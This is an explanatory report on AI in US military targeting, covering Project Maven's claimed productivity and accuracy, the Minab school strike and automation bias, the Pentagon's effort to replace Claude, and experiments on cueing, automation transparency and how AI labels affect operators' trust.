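Soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven for directing strikes in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. They practised finding and choosing targets and assigning them to units, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds against practice targets. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study, that about 20 people in the corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than two thousand staff. That cell is widely considered the most efficient in US military history.

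Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The study does not attribute its quotations, give a source for the two staff numbers, or say what "performance" means or how anyone measured it. It set out to explain how the Army had managed to build the software, not to test the result. The two staff numbers may also not be comparable. The 2,000 could include people elsewhere who supplied the older cell with intelligence, while the 20 may leave out the engineers and intelligence staff whose work feeds Maven.

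CSIS has since quoted the comparison as "the most striking publicly available measure" of Maven's productivity. Anyone who sees it in several places may think it has been confirmed, but all the repetitions trace back to one passage.

Even an exact figure would measure how much work each person does, not how often the targets are right. Army leaders hope Maven will help units make a thousand decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

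The study does contain some encouraging evidence about what users notice. Soldiers saw that a detection algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. These people knew they were using AI and did not over-rely on it. They also worked beside engineers in an exercise where they were expected to find faults.

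Maven can tailor its interface to a user's role and clearance. This protects secrets and lets allies use the system, but it means a commander may not see everything that led an analyst to doubt a detection.

### Detection accuracy

The public accuracy figures for Maven's detectors come from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The Pentagon appears to have published no newer figures. Image recognition has improved since 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to the models that US forces used in 2026.

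These figures do help show why it matters how people use a detector. Suppose there are 100 vehicles in an area. The detector boxes 60 of them, and an analyst working alone would find 84. An analyst who looks only at the boxes will find at most 60. One who also searches the rest of the image, and finds 84% of the 40 vehicles the detector missed, will find about 94 in total. The total of 94 is optimistic, because vehicles the detector misses are probably harder for a person to spot too.

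Analysts can catch Maven's false detections by validating its labels, but finding the vehicles it missed takes a full search of the image. Much of the time the detector saves comes from skipping that search. CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour because analysts can validate its labels quickly, but this reasoning accounts only for false detections.

### Checking a picture that someone else assembled

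*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph from August, argues that systems like Maven change what headquarters staff do as well as speeding up their work. Staff used to collect reports, match them and build a picture by hand. Now software does much of the sorting and matching and suggests explanations, so staff move from assembling the picture to interpreting it, judging the risks and deciding what to do. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that people used to spend roughly 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it.

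Pfaff acknowledges that this makes trust harder to justify. An operator can check a classifier's report of a tank against the sensor data, but can't check a proposed plan or a forecast of the enemy's intentions that way. Even the outcome is weak evidence, since a failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have relied on a coincidence in the data. Operators then tend to trust output that agrees with their own experience, which can reinforce their biases. Pfaff proposes judging how well the whole system of people, software and data fits its surroundings, including whether it makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps people form plausible explanations and improves their decisions over time.

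His opening example shows an interpreter doing well. A model flags armoured vehicles in a valley as spread too widely for defence and too irregularly for attack. The soldiers suspect a feint or a hidden air-defence battery, and look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea. Although they did not assemble the picture, they can test it by asking for new evidence.

They also had a reason to ask, because the model had flagged something as odd. An interpreter has no such reason when a map shows an ordinary barracks where one is supposed to be. She can open the image behind a yellow box, but a database entry may have only an old image behind it, or none. She also can't tell that a report is missing if it never reached the system. Pfaff divides machine output into identifications that people can check and plans that they can't. An outdated record belongs with the identifications,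 since looking at the place would expose the error, but nobody looks without a prompt.

People who assembled the picture by hand may have got such prompts by accident. Someone who fetches an image from one system and a site description from another has a chance to notice that one is ten years older than the other. No study in this literature appears to have measured how often that happened, and staff tired of copying data between screens surely missed a good deal. Still, some of Cukor's 97% may have served as an unplanned check on the sources.

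### Maven in the war with Iran

In the statement, Stanley credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. More than 1,000 of the strikes came in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, Stanley said the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

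Stanley's account of how much Maven sped up targeting is harder to interpret. He says in his statement that Maven cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time for synchronising targeting in the region from weeks to hours. The two claims presumably cover different steps, but he does not define those steps.

According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which summarises a talk Stanley gave in March, Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into a common picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated plans that included the direction of attack and the munitions. Sources familiar with the operations told Lyngaas that AI tools such as Anthropic's model Claude had flagged potential targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*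 (2026) reports that Claude also ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

These sources don't give the number of targets that a model discovered, as opposed to those that had been in a military database for years and only passed through Maven before being struck. They also don't report how many of the 13,000 targets the planners had identified correctly.

### The strike on the school at Minab

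Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh school and its grounds on 28 February and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school, which had a website, stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that commercial satellite images show the school walled off from the compound with its own entrances by 2017, and with painted walls, a football pitch and play markings by 2018.

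The US military's main targeting database still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility. Some American analysts had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Because the correction never reached the data behind Maven's map, the map could not show it.

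Early accounts of the school strike played down AI's role. Gizmodo relayed a New York Times report in which officials called AI an "unlikely" cause and suspected human error. It also reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed that label to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* made the same case, and added that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new and old satellite photographs.

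In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry gave Bloomberg a fuller account. They still blamed outdated intelligence, along with a hurried schedule, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's report that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. In earlier wars, staff had spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets, and Maven had helped cut much of that work to minutes.

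The two sets of accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake and failed to correct it in the database. The officials in the later accounts say that reliance on AI removed a chance to catch it. Several news outlets repeated Bloomberg's findings but added no independent evidence.

| Claim about Minab | Who makes it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| The targeting database was out of date | Officials in several press investigations | Well |
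| Some staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence | Anonymous officials involved in the inquiry | Specific, but the inquiry is unpublished |
| Maven recommended the school site as a target | EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), citing Bloomberg | Thinly, by a second-hand summary |
| AI decided by itself to attack the school | No official with knowledge of the strike | Not supported |

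In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That finding does not establish what AI contributed to the strike.

NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite imagery that was seven years old and did not show the school. But the walls and playground were already visible in commercial images by early 2019, seven years before the strike. Perhaps "seven years" is approximate and the image predated these changes, or perhaps the image showed them and nobody recognised them. A newer image would have helped only in the first case.

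If the officials are right about the staff at Central Command, Minab is a case of automation bias in which the staff knew they were using AI but were wrong about what it checked. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. A yellow box or an "AI" label would not have corrected the staff's misunderstanding, but a date beside each target showing when somebody last compared the record with a current image might have.

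Thirty analysts spending 15 minutes on each site could have made such a comparison for 1,000 sites in little more than eight hours. Semafor's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this. Zee News reports that no member of the teams that look for risks to civilians reviewed the site. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's main centre for this work shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025.

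Palantir has since added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the tool told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. Staff who expect Maven to catch old intelligence will now be partly right. That makes it more important to know how much the tool misses, but nobody has published this information.

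### The September hearing and the military's answer

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI has shaped, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* includes Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and three researchers, but nobody from the Pentagon.

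Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." In a statement that Democracy Now! broadcast, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He also said AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days.

This answers the fear that a machine will choose whom to kill. But the witnesses were concerned that a person may approve a target without any real opportunity to check it, which could happen even if Hegseth's and Cooper's statements are true. According to EconoTimes, retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision at Minab. If so, having a human make the decision did not prevent the school from being hit.

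The best argument for speed, which Lyngaas mentions, is that whoever decides faster in battle has the advantage. This applies well to a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but much less to a building that had stood in the same place for years, on the first day of a campaign whose timing Washington had chosen. A targeting system could account for this by requiring a recent image before a strike on any fixed site, while allowing faster strikes on moving targets.

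Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, one of the witnesses, later told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. O'Connor also reports former officials' view that the software largely worked as programmed, but the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

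### Replacing Claude, and knowing where AI is

While Maven was in heavy use, the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude, the language model inside it. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from products they used in their work for the department. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

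Claude was hard to replace. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply switch on other models, because connecting one to classified networks takes a lot of work. Palantir's software may work with many models, as the company says, but the obstacle in this case was the network. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified use.

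Claude was in a known layer of Maven, which Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform, and no public evidence shows that the Pentagon had trouble finding it there. It is less clear whether Claude left code or text elsewhere in the system. CSIS raises the possibility that the government or its contractors used AI to write some of Maven's code, but notes that none of them has said so explicitly. Disconnecting a model would not remove code it had written or a summary it had added to a target's file.

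Users could also miss a change of model. Customers of Palantir's commercial product can pick a model from a catalogue, but classified networks offered very little choice. If a different model replaced Claude in the same interface, an officer who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong might expect the same errors from a model with different weaknesses.

Other evidence suggests that the department does not always know where it has used AI or how well it is performing. In 2024, reports linked AI to strikes in Iraq that had killed civilians. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that the department, when pressed, said it was impossible to determine whether AI had been used. Hehir campaigns for limits on such systems, but the statement came from the department.

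In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once they were in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this. The Pentagon office that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts.

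## Experiments on highlighted targets and on displays that explain the automation

Maven draws a yellow box around each vehicle its detector finds, and an analyst who searches only the boxes misses whatever the detector missed. Psychologists began measuring such misses for the US Army in the 1990s, using arrows and frames that pointed to hidden targets, a technique called cueing. The Army now builds cues into what it calls aided target recognition. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) describes this technology in head-mounted and vehicle displays.

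Later experiments tested two possible remedies. One is to have the automation organise information and leave the decision to the operator. The other is to show the operator how the automation works.

### Finding the tank and missing the nuclear weapon

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) tested eight civilians from the University of Illinois and eight military personnel, most of whom worked with the university's officer training programme. Each participant wore glasses that imitated a see-through helmet display and sat in a small room whose walls showed hilly terrain. Playing army scouts, they searched for camouflaged objects, identified tanks and soldiers as friendly or hostile, and reported each object's compass direction. While searching, they also had to press a button whenever a bar on the display passed a mark.

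A green arrow pointed toward some objects and turned into a frame once the object came into view. These cues were never wrong. The most important target, a nuclear device, never had a cue and appeared in only a tenth of the trials, always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The researchers told participants that reporting it took priority, and they made it stand out from the background more than the other targets.

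| Target | Cue | How often participants found it |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | Always | Nearly always |
| Soldier | Never | Nearly always |
| Land mine | Half the time | Nearly always, with or without the cue |
| Nuclear device beside a soldier | Never | 72% |
| Nuclear device beside a cued tank | Never | 53% |

Mines provide the fairest measure of the benefit of cueing because they appeared both with and without a cue. Participants found cued mines much faster (p = .0001) but did not find significantly more of them (p = .17). The drawback of cueing appeared with the nuclear device, which participants missed in 47% of trials when it was beside a cued tank and 28% when it was beside an uncued soldier (p = .002).

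Yeh and colleagues call this cognitive tunnelling. Searchers look where the arrow points because they expect to find something there, and their attention stays on that place. They can then miss other objects that pass through their field of view.

Participants may also have stopped searching too soon. Each trial ended when they reported one object, and those who found the nuclear device usually did so faster than others found the tank or soldier beside it. An arrow that leads straight to the tank leaves less time to come across the device first. The experiment cannot show whether the cue narrowed the search or shortened it. A rule to keep looking after the first find would lengthen a short search, but it might not help someone whose attention stays inside the frame. The cue also always came with a tank and never with a soldier, so the tanks themselves may explain some of the difference.

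Half the participants saw the frame directly over the target. For the other half, it stayed near the bottom of the display and showed only that the target was somewhere in view. The first group found cued objects no faster than the second and was less accurate at telling friend from foe (p = .05). Yeh and colleagues had warned that a frame could cover the details people need to identify a target, but they were unsure whether this caused the lower accuracy. The first group did find more of the nuclear devices that appeared beside soldiers (p = .05), perhaps because symbols that moved with the terrain made it easier to attend to both.

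### When the cue is wrong

Later experiments included cues that were sometimes wrong. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and look for camouflaged targets, with cues that were right either every time or 75% of the time. Yeh's dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), which Wickens supervised, reports that people noticed more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cueing was partly reliable. Presumably they kept searching because they could not count on the cue.

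A cue can be wrong fairly often and still save time. NUI Lab, a research group that studies augmented-reality displays, found that one correct guide cut response time by eight seconds. If a cue saves eight seconds when it is right, and is right 75% of the time, it saves an average of six seconds per target before counting its errors. It remains worthwhile as long as a wrong cue adds less than 24 seconds. This reasoning works for a search party looking for a lost hiker, but not for a gunner, because a wrong cue may lead the gunner to fire at the wrong vehicle.

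*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 56 people searched a room containing 48 objects for one they had just seen, either unaided or with a cue in a headset. The cue that helped most when it was right was also the one people most often followed blindly when it was wrong. A buyer who compares displays only by average search time could therefore choose the one whose errors users are least likely to catch.

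Although rare errors can lead people to follow a detector blindly, frequent errors give them a reason to switch it off. Designers typically set an alerting system to produce more false alarms and fewer misses because they assume that a miss is worse. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) warns that many false alarms create a "cry-wolf effect", in which people ignore the system even when it is right.

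People may struggle to find the right level of caution if reliability keeps changing. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants sorted shapes into two categories with the help of an automated hint. The aid's overall reliability affected their performance when each level of reliability had its own block of trials. When the researchers mixed the levels at random, overall reliability mattered less and the accuracy of the particular hint mattered more. Sorting shapes is very different from finding tanks, but a detector that works well in sunshine and badly in fog also mixes good and bad hints, and its users may never settle on how much to trust it.

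### Aids that organise and aids that recommend

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested whether an aid that recommends a decision does more harm when it is wrong than one that leaves the decision to the operator, as an arrow does. Eighteen participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units and chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy. One aid organised the relevant information without ranking the choices. Three others made recommendations, ranging from a ranked list of every possible pairing to a single best choice. The aids were wrong 20% of the time in one condition and 40% in another.

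Correct automation made decisions faster. When the automation made fewer errors, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did, but when it made more errors, both reduced accuracy. Rovira and colleagues advised that designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations should instead give users organised information or a way to inspect the raw data.

This is probably because a user can act on a recommendation without looking at the map. The user still has to compare a table of distances with something, and may notice a wrong entry while doing so.

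A test that reports only overall accuracy can hide most of this difference. Imagine users who decide correctly 95% of the time when their aid is right. When it is wrong, they decide correctly 60% of the time with a recommendation and 85% with organised information. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

| Aid is right | Overall accuracy with a recommendation | Overall accuracy with organised information |
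|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 88% | 93% |
| 95% of the time | 93% | 94.5% |
| 99% of the time | 94.7% | 94.9% |

The two aids look equally good in the bottom row, but users who get the recommendation still make the wrong decision in 40% of the cases where the aid fails, so a fair comparison has to score those cases separately.

Recording whether participants checked the evidence can also help distinguish those who misjudged it from those who never looked. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, a 2012 study, used a similar military task with an aid that was right either 80% or 100% of the time. It scored participants' decisions and logged how often they opened a window that let them verify the information.

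Leaving decisions to automation does not always reduce awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that people had a lower workload and higher situational awareness when the automation selected among the options, though their performance improved only slightly. They may have had more attention left for the rest of the task. Having the person and the computer generate options together worked worse than leaving it to either alone.

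The reassuring results for organised information may not apply to embedded AI, even though most of it detects, merges, translates or sorts and does not recommend anything. Participants in Rovira's experiment could still see the map, whereas an operator who wants to check a fused track or a Hebrew transcript may have no raw data on the screen to compare it with. A classification can also amount to a recommendation. The label on a Patriot track, for example, largely decided whether the crew could fire. Information alone can do harm too, as it did in the experiment with the nuclear device, where the cues were always correct and never told anyone what to do.

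### What an agent should show about itself

Designers often respond to operators blindly following automation by making it more transparent, but "transparent" has two opposite meanings. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes "seeing-through" from "seeing-into". In the first sense, automation is transparent if users barely notice it, as when someone steers a distant robot and feels present at the scene. In the second, it is transparent if users can observe what it is doing and why. A radio that changes frequency without notifying its operator is transparent only in the first sense.

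The experiments concern the second sense. Many use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. An agent here is software or a robot that works on a task with some independence. The model applies Endsley's three levels of situational awareness to the agent, covering what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is.

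One series of experiments used a simulated robot, the Autonomous Squad Member, that accompanies infantry on foot. Participants watched it on video as it moved through a town, followed the information about it and looked out for threats. They could not control it. The display used small symbols, and each run showed more or fewer of them:

| Level | Question about the robot | Example on the display |
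|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it doing? | Its battery charge and the number of its next waypoint |
| 2 | Why? | A clock, meaning that saving time is its priority |
| 3 | What does it expect? | A red box beside the clock for an expected delay, and a pale red border for uncertainty |

If the robot turns off the squad's route, a participant can see from the first level that it is still heading for waypoint 3. The clock shows that the robot is trying to save time, which suggests an obstacle on the usual road. The red box shows that the robot still predicts a late arrival, so the squad may want to wait.

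Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen reported in 2017 that participants who saw more of this information understood the robot's situation better and predicted more accurately what would happen next. An eye-tracker also recorded longer fixations on the display, which could be a drawback because someone looking at the robot's symbols is not looking at the street. Another experiment with the robot found no effect on awareness, workload or the detection of targets in its surroundings, so neither the benefit nor the drawback is certain.

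### Results from the 17 experiments and a newer one

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three databases, found 1,714 articles and kept the 17 experiments that met their criteria. Nine of these had a military setting. Nine of the 17 measured situational awareness and showed either an improvement or no effect.

Some of the null results may be due to how the studies measured awareness. In a simulated mission with a helicopter and drones, participants who saw the agent's reasoning and projections scored higher on SAGAT's factual questions, but not on SART's self-ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

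The benefits of explaining the automation were clearest when an agent proposed something and a person had to accept or reject it. In two similar experiments, participants defended a base with unmanned land, air and sea vehicles and judged an agent's plans. With more explanation, they accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones. Performance also tended to improve with explanation when people supervised automation and could step in. The results were unclear when people only monitored the automation, and few of those experiments measured performance. Operators of embedded AI often have no proposal to accept or reject, so their work differs from the work in which the benefits were clearest.

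*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a more recent experiment, had less encouraging results for explanations. It compared medium with high transparency and found that high transparency helped participants accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice. They accepted 94% of the correct advice with high transparency and 88% with medium (p < .001). With medium transparency, participants rejected more correct advice when the aid was less reliable, and high transparency removed this effect. Within the high-transparency group, people with the more reliable aid caught fewer of its errors than people with the less reliable one (p = .02).

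In that experiment, the fuller explanations seem mainly to have stopped people from discarding good advice, while a good record still made them less vigilant. The base-defence results suggest the opposite effect, possibly because the explanations there exposed the flaws in bad plans. For example, a plan that sends the slowest boat to the most urgent job looks wrong once the reasoning is visible. But if a vision model misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher, an explanation that cites "a long vehicle with a flat roof" adds detail to the mistake without exposing it.

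Explanations can also lead operators to check less. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which airline pilots reviewed suggested diversions to other airports and verified the plans less when the planning software was more transparent. This was an efficient use of their time if the display already showed what they needed, but it was automation bias if they took the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. A fair test would include plans with convincing but wrong explanations.

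### The price of a fuller display

The experiments give only limited support to the concern that more information on the screen could overload people. Two of the 17 found that transparency increased workload. One was the eye-tracking experiment with the squad robot. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra text participants had to read. The remaining studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction. Some participants had less to work out for themselves once the display showed what the agent was doing.

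Explanations can draw attention away from the task even when people do not feel overworked. The best evidence comes from three experiments with licensed operators in simulated nuclear control rooms. In the first two, displays showed automatic activity next to the valves and pumps involved, and operators had a lower workload and responded faster. The third added separate displays about an agent that was starting up the whole plant. Operators' reported awareness and workload did not improve, and they detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks.

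Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate displays captured their attention. If so, an explanation can distract operators, as the arrow distracted scouts from the nuclear device. But the third experiment also used more independent automation, so it does not prove that placing the explanation on a separate screen caused the harm.

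Soldiers on foot face a similar choice about where to display information. In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) studied the trade-off between a helmet display, which clutters the view, and a handheld one, which makes the soldier look down. A confidence score on every target could cover the terrain on a visor or go unread on a handheld screen.

Emphasis can also distract people. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) marked abnormal instrument readings in a simulated armoured vehicle with either red type or larger type. Awareness scores were lower with the larger type. The eye-tracking data suggested the larger type drew attention to the instruments and away from the fighting.

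In one experiment with unmanned vehicles, people took longer to respond to an agent's plans when they saw more of its reasoning. Army leaders hope that 20 people using Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each person 72 seconds per decision. Ten more seconds of reading per decision would reduce the total to about 878 an hour, or require nearly three more people. The delay is worthwhile if the explanation prevents a strike on the wrong building, but not if it appears on every target and nobody learns anything from it. Designers could show explanations automatically only for doubtful items, such as a track on which two sensors disagree, and let the operator open the rest on request.

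### From students and simulators to trained crews

Twelve of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task, typically students or local residents. Four used specialists, with nuclear operators in one, airline pilots in another and car drivers in two. The remaining experiment did not describe its participants. So none of the nine military experiments is known to have tested military specialists. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

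In the search for the nuclear device, soldiers and civilians showed the same trends on most measures, which gives some reason to think that the basic attention effect applies to both groups. But with eight people in each group, only a large difference would have shown up. The soldiers did remember the positions of objects better. They tended to link an object to the terrain, for example a tank to the hill it stood on, whereas civilians tried to memorise where it had appeared on the wall.

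Pei and colleagues tested 30 men whom they describe as professionals. Awareness was lower when the vehicle automated more steps, such as selecting and loading ammunition, and higher when a warning combined sound with a map than when it used only one. Skilled participants scored higher than beginners, but the difference was not statistically significant. "Skilled" meant only that someone had used the simulator at least five times, so the study provides little evidence about a crew that has worked together for two years.

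Real crews also do more at once than most laboratory participants. Chen and Terrence simulated the work of a soldier who is both gunner and robot operator and receives imperfect visual and tactile cues to targets. This is closer to conditions in a crowded vehicle, where someone may follow a cue because another task is waiting. Crews also have some protection against bad cues that student participants lack, since they know their equipment and can ask a colleague or another unit for a second opinion.

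The aids in these experiments made errors far more often than a good deployed system would. Participants whose aid is wrong once in every four or five trials soon learn to expect mistakes. An operator of such a system may see hundreds of correct identifications before a wrong one, and the prevalence effect may make that one easier to miss. The laboratory figures may therefore understate how often trained crews would follow a mistake, even if the crews are better at the task.

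In all these experiments, participants also knew that automation was present. A scout who sees an arrow or a frame on a visor can tell that a computer put it there and can decide to look elsewhere, much as an analyst can look outside Maven's yellow boxes. Someone who reads an explanation of a robot's plan already knows about the robot. But a commander who mistakes a machine-translated sentence for a linguist's work sees no sign of automation to distrust, and so has no reason to open an explanation.

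## Telling operators that AI is involved: surveys, experiments and rules

Explaining what the automation is doing helps only people who know it is there. Pollsters have measured how many civilians recognise AI in products they use, and the results depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

### Recognising AI in everyday products

Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023) reports a survey of 11,004 American adults in December 2022. In six multiple-choice questions, respondents picked out the product or service that uses AI. At least half answered each question correctly, but only three in ten got all six right. The hardest item was an email service that sorts messages into spam, which about half recognised as using AI. It is also the closest of the six to embedded AI in a military system, since a spam filter removes messages before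 the user sees them.

These figures probably overstate public awareness, because a multiple-choice question reveals that one of the options uses AI. Gallup gave no such hint when it surveyed nearly 4,000 American adults in late 2024. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports that 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, 50% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Gallup then asked about six kinds of product that it counts as AI-enabled, such as navigation apps and streaming services. Almost all respondents (99%) had used at least one that week, and half of those who had answered "no" had used five or six.

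Some of these people may have disagreed with Gallup about what counts as AI. A weather-app user, for example, may think of forecasting as ordinary computing. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri are a fairer test. Among people who said they had not used AI that week, 35% had used a voice assistant, as had 47% of those who were unsure and 71% of those who said they had. Weighting these shares by group size shows that nearly half of all voice-assistant users did not say they had used AI.

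No published survey appears to have asked military personnel which of their own systems contain AI. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* mentions research on Australian and Korean soldiers, but that research concerns their attitudes to AI, not whether they can tell when they are using it. The closest evidence comes from background questions in an experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, asked 236 cadets whether they had used nine everyday applications, including translation websites, and whether each one uses AI. Cadets averaged 0.58 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for 702 civilians of similar age and education. The score seems to reflect use as well as recognition, so it does not mean that cadets recognised 58% of the applications. The civilians also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets,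 when AI was much less in the news.

A survey about military systems would be harder to run than one about Siri. Researchers would need to know which systems contain AI models before they could score the answers, and much of that information is secret or scattered among contractors.

### The same advice from a machine or a person

Operators might treat an item differently if they were told it came from AI. Experimenters study this by giving people the same advice and changing only its stated source.

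*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. An adviser then offered an identification, and they could keep their answer or change it. The adviser was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested. Each participant completed ten rounds, a few of them without an adviser. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of how the adviser was described.

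Participants changed their answers more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when it was described as still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect an unproven human analyst to make mistakes and think even an unfinished algorithm might do better. Describing the adviser as well tested raised the rate of switching by 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the human.

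The AI label made the most skilled participants less likely to switch, even when the algorithm was well tested. Those who had identified all five practice aircraft correctly switched about 24% of the time for a well-tested analyst, 20% for a well-tested algorithm and 16% for an algorithm still in testing.

Willingness to follow AI advice also varied with people's knowledge of AI, but it did not rise or fall steadily as knowledge increased. In the statistical model, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched on its advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Switching less is not automatically better, but people with more background also seem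 to have chosen better when to switch. Among participants who had done badly during practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. The same "AI" label on a military display might therefore make some operators too trusting and have little effect on others, depending on their background in AI.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to the West Point cadets. The cadets switched after 6.5% of the AI's suggestions and 6.1% of the human's, a difference that was not statistically significant. They paid much more attention to testing, switching 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing (p < .001). The comparable civilians did not respond significantly to either description. (The study's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups, without explaining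 why, so the comparisons are more dependable than the levels.)

The cadets were also less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, their estimated chance of doing so was 8.3%, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% of their practice answers correct, compared with 52% for the civilians, which is close to chance. The estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took the test.

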